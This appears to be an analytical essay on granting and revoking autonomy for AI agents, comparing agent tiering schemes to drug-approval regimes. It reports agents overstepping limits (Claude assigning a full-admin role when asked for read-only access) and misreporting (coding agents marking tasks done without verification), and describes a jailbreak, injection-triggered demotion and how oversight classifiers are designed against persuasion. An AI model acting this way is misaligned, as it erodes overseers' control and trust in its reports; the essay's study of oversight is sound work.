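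The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic was willing to fix the problem. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to repair the safeguards or withdraw Fable 5, and Amodei refused. Senior officials called the export controls a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and said a prompt fix or pause would have prevented the order. But a source close to Anthropic said the company never refused to fix anything and never received the details, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

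Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Officials saw this as "proof" of a national security problem, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, thought the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic later tested eight other models, several older and weaker, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration.

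Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside cybersecurity experts also told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same issue. A U.S. official said the government had run its own tests, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how unusual the jailbreak was, but not necessarily its handling of the warning.

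The suspension also harmed people who had no part in the dispute. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every tool that called either model and consider disabling or rerouting it. Switching to another model could require new checks of contracts, data rules and internal policies.

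On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 U.S. companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests, which made the product somewhat less useful. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models and more help with testing.

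Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not say how low those risks had to be. Anthropic reports that government researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to tell why the old ones had been unacceptable.

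### Criteria for suspending and restoring

Anthropic and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disagree about how much to regulate AI, but they made much the same complaint about the suspension. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Londoño opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the improvised process might be worse, because nobody knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Londoño wants Congress to require published reasons and a chance to appeal.

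Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were just extremely hawkish. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. An organisation might have the same problem with its own agents, because the teams that run them have a reason not to report faults if managers revoke authority unpredictably.

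The case is only weak evidence about human revocation in general, because the government was already in conflict with Anthropic over military uses of its models and was suspending a product used worldwide, not lowering one agent's tier. But people made this decision, and that did not ensure clear reasons or reasonable notice. An automatic trigger could have been just as crude. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, companies would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

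There was some accountability afterwards. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, had to answer a House committee's questions in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

The officials could have used a written standard and still exercised human judgement. The phenformin order had one, and Anthropic is now drafting another with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. That standard would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily others can obtain the technique. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure.

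The European Commission has had a more regular procedure since August 2, 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It must state its grounds and normally hear the provider first, but it can act sooner in urgent cases. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no numerical trigger for withdrawal, so officials must judge whether a risk is serious enough to justify it.

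A shop that wants managers to decide every demotion could write down what evidence justifies one, who may order it and what the agent must do to regain its tier. It would also need someone available at all times to decide. If the alert comes at 6 p.m. on Friday and the manager returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent can keep issuing bad refunds for 63 hours, no matter how good the criteria are.

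## The case for automatic decisions in both directions

A manager who is away for the weekend cannot promote or demote an agent. Some organisations therefore let software make both decisions, believing that human approval adds delay but no safety. While a good refund agent waits for a signature, the shop's staff spend almost seven extra hours a week on approvals. Requiring the signature makes the shop safer only if the manager sometimes refuses a promotion that the numbers support, and is usually right to refuse.

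The delays also multiply. A company with 50 agents, ten skills per agent and two promotions per skill must make 1,000 decisions before all its agents reach the top tier, and more after each demotion.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) gives this view some support, though only by analogy. In its experiment, teams of four AI agents played a game in which they escaped by giving a four-part password. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's part. A wrong password killed the agent that offered it, but if nobody offered one, the game eliminated an agent at random. The model that never learned to trust a reliable teammate did worst in every scenario that included unreliable teammates, and 99% of its deaths came from indecision. But the game's rules made hesitation deadly, whereas a shop that delays promoting an agent loses only some working hours.

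### Network repairs at Microsoft

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system from Microsoft's Azure networking group that repairs faults in a large cloud network. One agent classifies each incident, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result and can undo the repair. The agents have five levels of autonomy. At Level 0 they only advise, and at Level 1 an engineer approves each action in advance. At Level 2 the agents act alone and engineers review the work afterwards. Level 3 removes people from approved categories of incident, and Level 4 also lets the agents refine their own procedures.

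Promotion is automatic. The agents must meet a threshold on each of five metrics, and keep meeting it for a minimum period:

- The share of incidents they resolve correctly without human help.
- The average time from the start of an incident to a verified repair.
- The share of their actions that were unnecessary or wrong.
- How often the system has to undo a repair.
- How often engineers override their decisions.

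An agent must meet every threshold, so it can't make up for frequent reversals by working fast. But the first metric makes little sense at Level 0, where engineers carry out every repair. Someone still has to define success for an agent that only gives advice.

Demotion works through circuit breakers. If the failure rate for one category of incident passes a limit within a set time, the software lowers the agents' level for that category alone. If failures rise sharply across all categories, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice. Repeated overrides by engineers also trigger a review and may lead to demotion. With a breaker for each category, the shop in the earlier example could have stopped its agent from refunding late parcels in week 9 and still let it refund damaged goods.

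Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of incidents of well-understood kinds without human help, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, none of these repairs visibly affected customers, and there were no critical incidents. These results are good, but they provide little evidence about automatic promotion, because Malik gives no threshold values, no count of incidents or promotions, and no comparison with a period in which engineers approved each promotion.

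Other protections may also explain much of the safety record. Before each repair, software estimates how many services a failure would affect and blocks the repair if the number is too high. It also saves each device's configuration so that it can restore the settings. These measures limit the damage from a mistaken promotion, whether a person or a program granted it. The shop, however, cannot recover a refund once a fraudster has withdrawn the money.

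### A single score from AWS

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design Amazon Web Services published in August 2026, scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its latest 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each. Every agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in testing. It moves up only after its score has stayed at least five points above the bottom of the higher tier's range for a whole 50-action window. It loses that tier as soon as its score falls below the range.

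| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0 to 40 | None | Read and list information |
| Supervised | 41 to 70 | 46 | Write as well, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71 to 90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91 to 100 | 96 | Use every tool, with audits only afterwards |

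An agent can have a high average score despite a serious weakness. Suppose the shop's refund agent scores 95 on everything except safety, where it scores 60. Its overall score is 88, well inside the Trusted range. AWS therefore also sets a minimum safety score and demotes any agent that falls below it, whatever its overall score. The agent also loses its tier if the software detects an injection, which is text an attacker has planted to take control of it.

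AWS does not say where the floor for the safety score should be. The share of proposed actions that operators reject limits that score, so an agent with 30% rejections can score at most 70. But an agent with perfect marks elsewhere needs a safety score of just over 80 to pass 96 overall. Unless the floor is higher than that, operators could reject almost a fifth of the agent's proposals and it would still qualify for full access, which few managers would approve.

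Fifty actions are also a short record. The shop's agent would complete them in less than two days. An agent that makes a disastrous error in 1% of its actions has about a 61% chance of getting through 50 without one. AWS partly compensates by inserting artificial cases with known answers into live traffic. It also tests every change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools before release, and a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the new version. AWS reports no results from using the scheme.

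### Permission for each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users to approve most commands before it ran them. In its auto mode, a classifier makes these decisions instead. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps in October.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which Claude can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can reverse the edits. Most other actions go to a classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and its second stage reasons more carefully about whatever the first one flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's commands but not Claude's explanations, so that Claude can't persuade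 it to make a bad decision. It treats any step Claude chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked this, catching the kind of mistake that human approval is supposed to catch.

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives Claude the reason, and Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. If no user is present, the software ends the session.

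Unlike the Microsoft and AWS schemes, auto mode doesn't let Claude earn a higher tier through good work, and past safe commands don't exempt the next one from the check. But each permitted command still grants Claude a little autonomy without human review, and a fixed trigger demotes it to manual approval. Anthropic has also tested the classifier directly against people, and that comparison is the best available evidence on whether human approval adds safety.

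### What people approved

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

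The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The overlap matters even more to the case against requiring human approval. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier would have improved detection by about half a percentage point and interrupted that person for every command.

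Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and the test conditions may have made people look worse than they are. The testers had no projects or customers of their own to lose, and a developer might read a command more carefully if it could delete a year of their work. But people who know they are being evaluated have some reason to be alert, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The gap is so large that realistic stakes would probably narrow it but not close it, at least for long runs of routine prompts.

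Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with those that used auto mode. It took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

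This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model did the grading, and it may miss some of the same harms as the classifier. A more basic problem is that the comparison covers only sessions that the safety systems flagged. Suppose 60 sessions in each mode ended in serious harm, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 in auto mode. The harmful shares would be 6% and 2.4%, close to Anthropic's figures, even though the modes had done equal harm. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to report harm as a share of all sessions.

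Delays can reduce how much work developers complete. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at business customers complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), though some of that difference may be because the busiest developers are the most eager to avoid prompts.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. When it first described the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, it conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. The experiment also casts doubt on auto mode's fallback, which passes the session from the classifier to a user after three blocks in a row, because users are much worse than the classifier at spotting dangerous commands. The user may be more alert after a break from prompts, but even early in their sessions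 the testers refused only about one dangerous command in six.

### Prompts and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they evidently read plans even if they click through commands. Plans arrive less often than prompts, cover more, and come before the user has spent time on the work.

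Promoting an agent is more like approving a plan. The shop's manager might decide on a new refund limit twice a year, with a month of records to read and time to ask what has changed. So the poor results for prompts don't show that human decisions on tiers would be equally poor. But the 39% figure is only suggestive, because users may reject a plan when they prefer a different design, and Anthropic did not test whether they catch dangerous plans.

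Much of the case against having managers grant autonomy depends on how long they take to decide. Suppose software nominates 100 refund agents for promotion, five of which are unfit, and each waits a week for a decision. The wait adds about 667 hours of approvals. A manager who catches unfit agents as rarely as the testers caught dangerous commands will stop fewer than one of the five, which works out to about 980 hours for each agent stopped. If careful review catches half of the unfit agents, that falls to about 267 hours each. If the manager also decides within a day, it falls to about 38.

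Anthropic's experiment also makes Weber and Taneja's warning about careless reviewers look more serious, which is a problem for automatic promotion. If the shop's employees caught mistakes at the testers' rate, an agent that got 7% of its refunds wrong would record an error rate of about 1% and pass the 2% limit. Microsoft's override rate and AWS's rejection rate have the same weakness, since both fall when people stop looking. A manager who read only the summary would be misled too, but could carefully check twenty refunds from the file before signing.

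Counting completed tasks is no safer unless something independent confirms that the agent completed them. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 real sessions with coding agents, recorded between April and October 2026. Agents marked 322 items on their to-do lists as complete after editing code. For 186 of these items (57.8%), there was no test or other verification between the edit and the mark. Much of that work may have been correct, but promotion software that counted the marks would be relying on the agent's own account of its success. Microsoft's design handles this better because a separate agent runs health checks after each repair and watches for the fault to return.

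These objections favour having software screen individual actions, since people tire quickly of that work, and having a person decide whether to raise an agent's tier. That decision is rare, and the person can base it on a fresh sample of checked work instead of the accumulated approvals. Auto mode already leaves room for this, since the user or the company's administrator decides whether to switch it on.

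### Approvals just before a deadline

Drug review is a useful test of considered human decisions because the FDA makes few of them and studies each one at length. It receives 100 to 150 applications for new drugs a year and approves about 60%, so its reviewers, like the users who read plans, often refuse. The agency also consults committees of outside experts. According to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, it usually follows their advice, and when it doesn't, it is usually more cautious than they are.

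But reviewers also face deadlines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency aims to finish nine in ten on time. The deadline is six months for priority drugs. For most others it was twelve months at first and ten after 1997. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that approvals clustered just before these deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later.

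Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) extended the analysis in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They found that a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, a pattern absent before the law. Among drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, they then compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. The odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved near a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The researchers suggest that reviewers under pressure cut short the final discussions about a drug's label and how to manage its risks.

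FDA officials had disputed the 2008 finding, and the later one was disputed too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious factors that could explain the link. After correcting both problems, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

If rushed approvals are more dangerous, careful review must normally add some safety, which supporters of fully automatic grants deny. If deadlines make no difference, their position looks stronger, because the extra time had no measurable benefit. But safety withdrawals are so rare that a study could easily miss a real effect on them.

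Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, later found the link too, though with a smaller effect. They followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, some of which Carpenter had also studied. Drugs approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Of the 123 safety events in the study, 61 were new boxed warnings, 59 were FDA safety communications and only three were withdrawals, as Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*.

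Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others, so speed was not dangerous in itself. Reviewers probably finish quickly when the evidence is clear and take until the deadline when an application is difficult. That would also explain some of the deadline effect, since the difficult drugs might have caused more problems however long the FDA spent on them.

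Reviewers also seem to hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that about 15% of U.S. approvals came in December, nearly twice the share expected if approvals were spread evenly across months. In a sample from Europe and Asia, 21% did. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs, and the excess was larger in years with an especially busy December. These drugs were no more novel than others. Companies also didn't seem to be timing weak applications for the end of the year, because drugs whose deadlines fell in December had no more adverse effects than the rest. Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure of safety, but the pattern is consistent with reviewers rushing to finish applications before the year ends.

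Cohen and colleagues also explain why the rush produces approvals and not refusals. An agency's drug approvals are easy to count, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear. A manager with an automation target is in much the same position, because each promotion of an agent shows up at once in the quarter's figures and the mistaken refunds come later.

Software has an advantage here because it applies the same threshold on the last day of December as on any other day. A company that leaves grants to human managers can get some of that benefit by giving them no quota and no penalty for answering "not yet". Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank" for drugs approved at busy times, so that regulators would review them again before they went on sale. The company could likewise hold any promotion signed in the last week of a quarter, keeping the agent at its old limit until someone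 had reread the file in the next quarter.

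## The case for grants that expire unless renewed

Reviewing a promotion the following quarter gives an organisation one chance to catch a hasty decision. If the promotion survives, the agent keeps its new limit until a trigger fires or a manager lowers it. An expiring grant instead ends on a set date unless someone shows that it should continue. Nobody has to find fault with the agent or decide to demote it, so the organisation can avoid much of the argument over whether software or a person should make demotion decisions.

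### When doing nothing ends the grant

Suppose the shop's manager lets the agent issue refunds of up to $50 by itself for 90 days from March 1. If the manager has not renewed the grant by May 30, employees go back to approving every refund. If the manager simply forgets the date, employees spend almost seven hours a week on approvals. If the grant were open-ended and the manager forgot about the agent, it would keep paying out money without anyone checking whether it still worked well. An expiring grant is therefore safe to neglect, provided that the shop can manage with employees approving every refund.

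The expiry date also shifts the burden of proof. Suppose the shop will not tolerate an error rate above 3%, and an employee audits 100 refunds and finds two wrong. The agent's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. A manager who needs proof that the agent is bad before demoting it would leave it alone, but one who needs proof that it is good before renewing it would let the grant lapse.

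Requiring proof of good work removes more bad agents, but if the audit is small, it also removes many good ones. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3%, an audit of 100 refunds must find no errors. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong would pass only 37% of the time. An audit of 500 refunds could allow up to eight errors, and the same agent would pass about 93% of the time. The shop's agent handles 500 refunds in two and a half weeks, but an agent that handled ten a week would need almost a year, so a 90-day grant would be too short for it.

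Expiry is also slow to stop a fault. A fault that begins at a random point in a 90-day grant will last 45 days on average before the renewal date. If the agent issues 200 refunds a week and 4.5% are wrong, at $50 each, that costs the shop about $2,900. An agent that issued a wrongful $50 refund every ten seconds would cost the shop more than that in ten minutes, so the shop would still need a trigger or an attentive manager to catch such a fault.

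### One-year licences for medicines

The European Union has licensed some medicines for a year at a time since 2006. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* lets a company get one of these conditional marketing authorisations before it has complete clinical data. The medicine must meet an unmet medical need, its benefits must appear to outweigh its risks, and the company must be likely to supply the missing data. The benefit of having the medicine immediately must also outweigh the risk of not yet having those data.

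In return, the company takes on "specific obligations", usually to finish or start particular studies by set dates. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes these obligations. The company must apply for renewal at least six months before its one-year authorisation expires and report its progress. EMA's committee on human medicines then has 90 days to give an opinion on whether the benefits still outweigh the risks and whether the obligations or their deadlines should change. The Commission makes the binding decision. Once the company has met its obligations, it can receive an ordinary authorisation.

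The first application is therefore due within six months of the original authorisation, before most confirmatory trials can finish. At that point the committee can check whether the company is keeping its promises, but it will rarely learn much more about whether the medicine works.

If the company applies for renewal on time, its one-year authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides, however long that takes. The regulation's stated reason is that medicines should be "not removed from the market except for reasons related to public health". The authorisation therefore expires automatically only if the company fails to apply in time. Otherwise, officials have to refuse the renewal to end it.

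### Eighteen months to end Translarna's authorisation

PTC Therapeutics' Translarna is a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal genetic disease that gradually destroys muscle, mainly in boys. It received a conditional authorisation on July 31, 2014, for patients who could still walk and whose disease was caused by one type of mutation. The first confirmatory trial failed, but it suggested that patients whose walking was already declining might respond better. In 2016 EMA's committee asked for another trial in those patients (EMA, 2024), and the annual renewals continued.

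The new trial enrolled 360 patients, 185 of them in the group that the committee expected to benefit most. After 72 weeks, the distance those patients could walk in six minutes had fallen by about 82 metres on Translarna and 90 metres on placebo. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The sequence that followed comes from EMA's *Translarna* and the agency's record of the authorisation:

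| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 14, 2023 | EMA's committee recommends against renewal |
| January 25, 2024 | The committee confirms its opinion after PTC asks for a re-examination |
| May 2024 | The Commission sends the opinion back and asks about additional data |
| June 27, 2024 | The committee adopts a third negative opinion |
| October 2024 | The committee confirms that opinion after another re-examination |
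| March 28, 2025 | The Commission refuses renewal, and the authorisation ends |

More than eighteen months passed between the first negative opinion and the end of the authorisation. Part of the delay came from a court judgment in March 2024, after which EMA convened a new group of neurology experts and returned to an earlier stage of the procedure. But the additional publications gave the committee little to reconsider. According to EMA, one combined three trials that the committee had already assessed, another measured how far 12 clinicians agreed about using the drug, and the third described a new patient registry. After the fourth opinion, the Commission took more than five months to decide, although RTTNews' *PTC* (2024) gave the expected wait as about 67 days.

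The committee did have some evidence in the drug's favour. Patients in a registry of people taking Translarna lost the ability to walk roughly 3.5 years later than patients in an older registry who did not take it. But the treated patients had also benefited from more recent advances in care, such as physiotherapy, and the two groups differed in their mutations and perhaps in their use of steroids. A shop would face the same problem if it compared complaints about an agent this year with complaints about its employees five years ago, before it changed couriers and rewrote its refund policy.

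Some use of Translarna continued after the European Commission decided not to renew its authorisation. PTC Therapeutics (2025) said that the Commission had pointed to provisions under which individual countries could allow the drug, and the company planned to supply it country by country. In France, ministers ended special reimbursement on June 17, 2025, and the drug is no longer available there, according to Institut de Myologie's *DMD* (2025). Britain decides separately from the EU, and Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna* reported that the drug remained approved for use in the National Health Service.

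Mothers of patients founded an association in Parma, Italy, the day after the Commission's decision and sued a month later. In January 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the association had no standing to sue, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *The GCEU denies standing to a patients’ association* (2026). The court did not need to consider whether the Commission was right about the drug.

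### Ocaliva and the faster route

Ocaliva, a treatment for an autoimmune disease that destroys bile ducts in the liver, left the EU market before its authorisation was due for renewal. It received a conditional authorisation in December 2016 because it lowered two blood markers of liver damage. The company had to submit final reports on two further studies by 2023, according to Apotheke Adhoc's *Ocaliva*.

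The main study compared how often patients on the drug and patients on placebo died, needed a liver transplant or developed liver failure. EMA's *Ocaliva* reports a hazard ratio of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.51), where 1 means no difference between the two groups. The Commission had asked EMA for a special review, which it can do whenever a medicine's quality, safety or effectiveness is in doubt. EMA's committee recommended revocation on June 27, 2024, and the Commission revoked the authorisation on August 30.

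Five days later, the president of the General Court suspended the revocation, and Ocaliva became an authorised medicine again. The president lifted the suspension on November 26. Advanz Pharma, which marketed the drug, stressed that this order considered only whether the company would suffer serious and irreparable damage, not the effect on patients or whether the revocation was valid. Apotheke Adhoc reported in October 2026 that the court had later dismissed the company's lawsuit. Patients already taking the drug could still receive it through compassionate-use or named-patient programmes, in which companies supply unauthorised medicines.

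The committee adopted its opinion on Ocaliva on the same day as its third opinion on Translarna. Even with a court challenge, Ocaliva's revocation took final effect four months before Translarna's non-renewal. The two cases show that an expiry date saves little time if authority continues while officials argue about renewing it. Two drugs are too few to establish which procedure is generally faster, especially as Translarna's had to restart.

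Expiry still gave EMA's committee one advantage with Translarna. A full re-evaluation was due every year, and the company had to confirm the drug's benefit; the committee did not have to prove that patients had been harmed. U.S. accelerated approval similarly requires companies to confirm a drug's benefit, but it has no expiry date, so the FDA has to begin a withdrawal procedure if they don't.

### Expiry dates for agents

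A shop can set a stricter end date for its grants. It could keep a table with one row for each task, listing what the agent may do alone, who is responsible for it, what evidence supported the grant and when the grant ends. On the end date, the software that controls the refund tool would start sending each refund request to an employee.

The software has to enforce the expiry date. If the date is recorded only in a spreadsheet and someone forgets the renewal, the agent keeps its access and the grant is effectively open-ended. The shop should also end a grant early when it replaces the agent's model.

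A grant can also cover a single task and then expire. A credential is the digital key that lets software use a tool. A shop could issue one that works for only ten minutes and only for a refund of up to $40 on a particular order. An attacker who stole it could do little with it, and an agent that misunderstood its instructions could not use it to refund other orders. Yue's email agent could have had a credential that covered only the messages she had approved for deletion.

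Short-lived credentials do not make anyone reconsider whether the agent deserves its tier. If software issues a new credential for every refund, it renews the agent's authority 200 times a week without anyone reviewing the agent's record. The shop could combine the two methods by having the software check, before issuing each credential, that the manager's 90-day grant is still in force.

### Routine renewals and paperwork

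Managers who must renew many grants may start signing without reading. When EMA published *Conditional marketing authorisation*, which covers the European scheme's first decade, it announced that 30 medicines had received conditional authorisations and that none had needed to be revoked or suspended. The committee may have chosen well, or it may have been reluctant to remove medicines. One of the 30, Translarna, stayed authorised after its first confirmatory trial failed.

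The risk grows with the number of grants. A company with 50 agents and ten skills each would have 500 grants, and renewing all of them every 90 days would mean about eight decisions per working day. Renewing only the riskiest 100 every 90 days and the rest once a year would reduce that to about three. The company could also let a grant lapse unless its file contained a fresh audit as well as a person's signature.

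Drug companies have complained about the work too. EFPIA (2015), the European pharmaceutical industry's association, listed the "high administrative efforts" of annual renewal among the scheme's problems and said that renewal overlapped with the assessment of periodic safety reports. For the shop, the work is worth doing because auditing 500 refunds at two minutes each takes about 17 hours, while approving every refund for 90 days takes about 86.

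A missed renewal does much more harm once the shop has moved its refund staff to other jobs, because customers then wait for their money when someone forgets a form. The European rule partly addresses this by distinguishing a company that applies late from a regulator that decides late. The shop could likewise extend the grant if the agent's team submitted its audit on time and the manager was slow. But the extension should end after, say, two weeks, because a disputed renewal could otherwise drag on as Translarna's did.

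### When the evidence is late

U.S. confirmatory trials are often late, and a bill introduced in 2022 would have made accelerated approvals expire after a set time unless the FDA confirmed that they were still warranted. In *The Accelerated Approval Program*, published by the Food and Drug Law Institute, Robles argues that delay alone does not justify withdrawing a drug, because a missing result is not evidence that the drug fails. If only the trial's schedule has changed since the approval, withdrawal would punish patients for the company's delay.

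Robles also doubts that the threat would work. The FDA would have more work, because it would have to justify continued approval for every promising drug with a late trial. Since the original reasons for approval would still hold, it would probably keep renewing approvals, and companies would learn that they could miss the deadline without losing approval. But if companies took the threat seriously, some might avoid accelerated approval, and patients would wait longer for their drugs.

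The first argument depends on why the evidence is late. Suppose 80% of a company's agents are sound, and teams deliver audits late for 10% of sound agents but 50% of unsound ones, perhaps because the teams have already seen bad results. Only 44% of the agents with late audits would be sound. If audits were late equally often for both groups, the figure would stay at 80%, and Robles would be right that lateness is not evidence about quality. A manager should therefore ask whether the team was short of staff or had begun the audit and stopped.

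Even when nothing can be inferred from lateness, a lapse does more harm in some cases than in others. A patient may lose the only available drug, whereas the shop's customer still gets a refund once an employee approves it. When an agent has such a fallback, ending its grant can be reasonable even if nobody suspects that it has failed. Robles's argument is stronger for an agent that is hard to replace.

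For drugs, Robles would instead penalise a company whose confirmatory trial was late by ending the new drug's legal protection from generic competitors, which typically lasts five years for a new chemical compound and twelve for a biological product. The drug would stay on sale. An organisation could likewise refuse new grants to a team whose audit was overdue, while letting the team's existing agent work under its current limit for a short, fixed time. That would put pressure on the people who could produce the evidence without taking a useful system away from the employees and customers who rely on it.

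## What each mistake costs and how quickly it can be undone

When an alarm sounds or an audit is overdue, a person has to look into it. Until they finish, the shop can leave its refund agent running, or it can suspend the agent and restore it if they find nothing wrong. A short calculation shows which option costs less.

### Suspending before or after the review

The calculation uses five quantities:

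- p is the chance that the alarm is real, meaning that the agent has gone bad.
- L is the harm a bad agent does each day, minus the value of the work it still saves.
- V is the value a good agent provides each day.
- d is the number of days a review takes if the agent keeps working until it ends.
- r is the number of days a good agent stays suspended if the shop stops it first.

If the shop reviews first, a false alarm costs only the reviewer's time, which the shop spends either way. A real alarm leaves a bad agent working for d more days, so the expected cost is p·L·d. If the shop suspends first, a real alarm does no further harm, but a false one deprives the shop of a good agent for r days, so the expected cost is (1 − p)·V·r. Suspending first is therefore better when

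p·L·d > (1 − p)·V·r

or, after dividing both sides by p·V·d, when

L/V > [(1 − p)/p] × [r/d]

Suppose one alarm in twenty is real and the review takes equally long whether the alarm is real or false. Suspending the agent during the review is then worthwhile only if the daily harm of a bad agent is more than 19 times the daily value of a good one (0.95/0.05 = 19). About one in twenty alarms from the shop's 2% dispute trigger would be real if an agent went bad once in seven years, because a good agent also sets off the trigger by chance in about 5% of weeks.

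To apply this to refunds, suppose staff cost $21 an hour. A good agent that handles 200 refunds a week then saves $140 of approval work, or $20 a day. Employees and good agents both get 1% of refunds wrong, while a bad agent gets 4.5% wrong, which is seven more mistakes a week. At $50 each, these cost $350. The bad agent still saves $140 of approval work, so the net loss is $210 a week, or $30 a day.

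That is far below the required $380. With a one-day review, suspending first would cost the shop $19 per alarm on average, and reviewing first would cost $1.50. Which option costs less depends on the size and speed of the mistakes. The last column below assumes that r equals d.

| What the bad agent does | L per day | V per day | L/V | Suspend first if more than this share of alarms is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
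| Gets 4.5% of $50 refunds wrong | $30 | $20 | 1.5 | 40% |
| Gets 4.5% of $500 refunds wrong | $480 | $20 | 24 | 4% |
| Issues a wrongful $50 refund every ten seconds | $432,000 | $20 | 21,600 | 0.005% |

Slow review favours neither policy if the delay is the same for both. But a manager might answer a live alarm within a day and take five days to restore a suspended agent, because the danger has passed. The harm would then have to exceed 95 times the value to justify suspending the agent. Phenformin had the opposite imbalance, because ordinary withdrawal proceedings were so slow.

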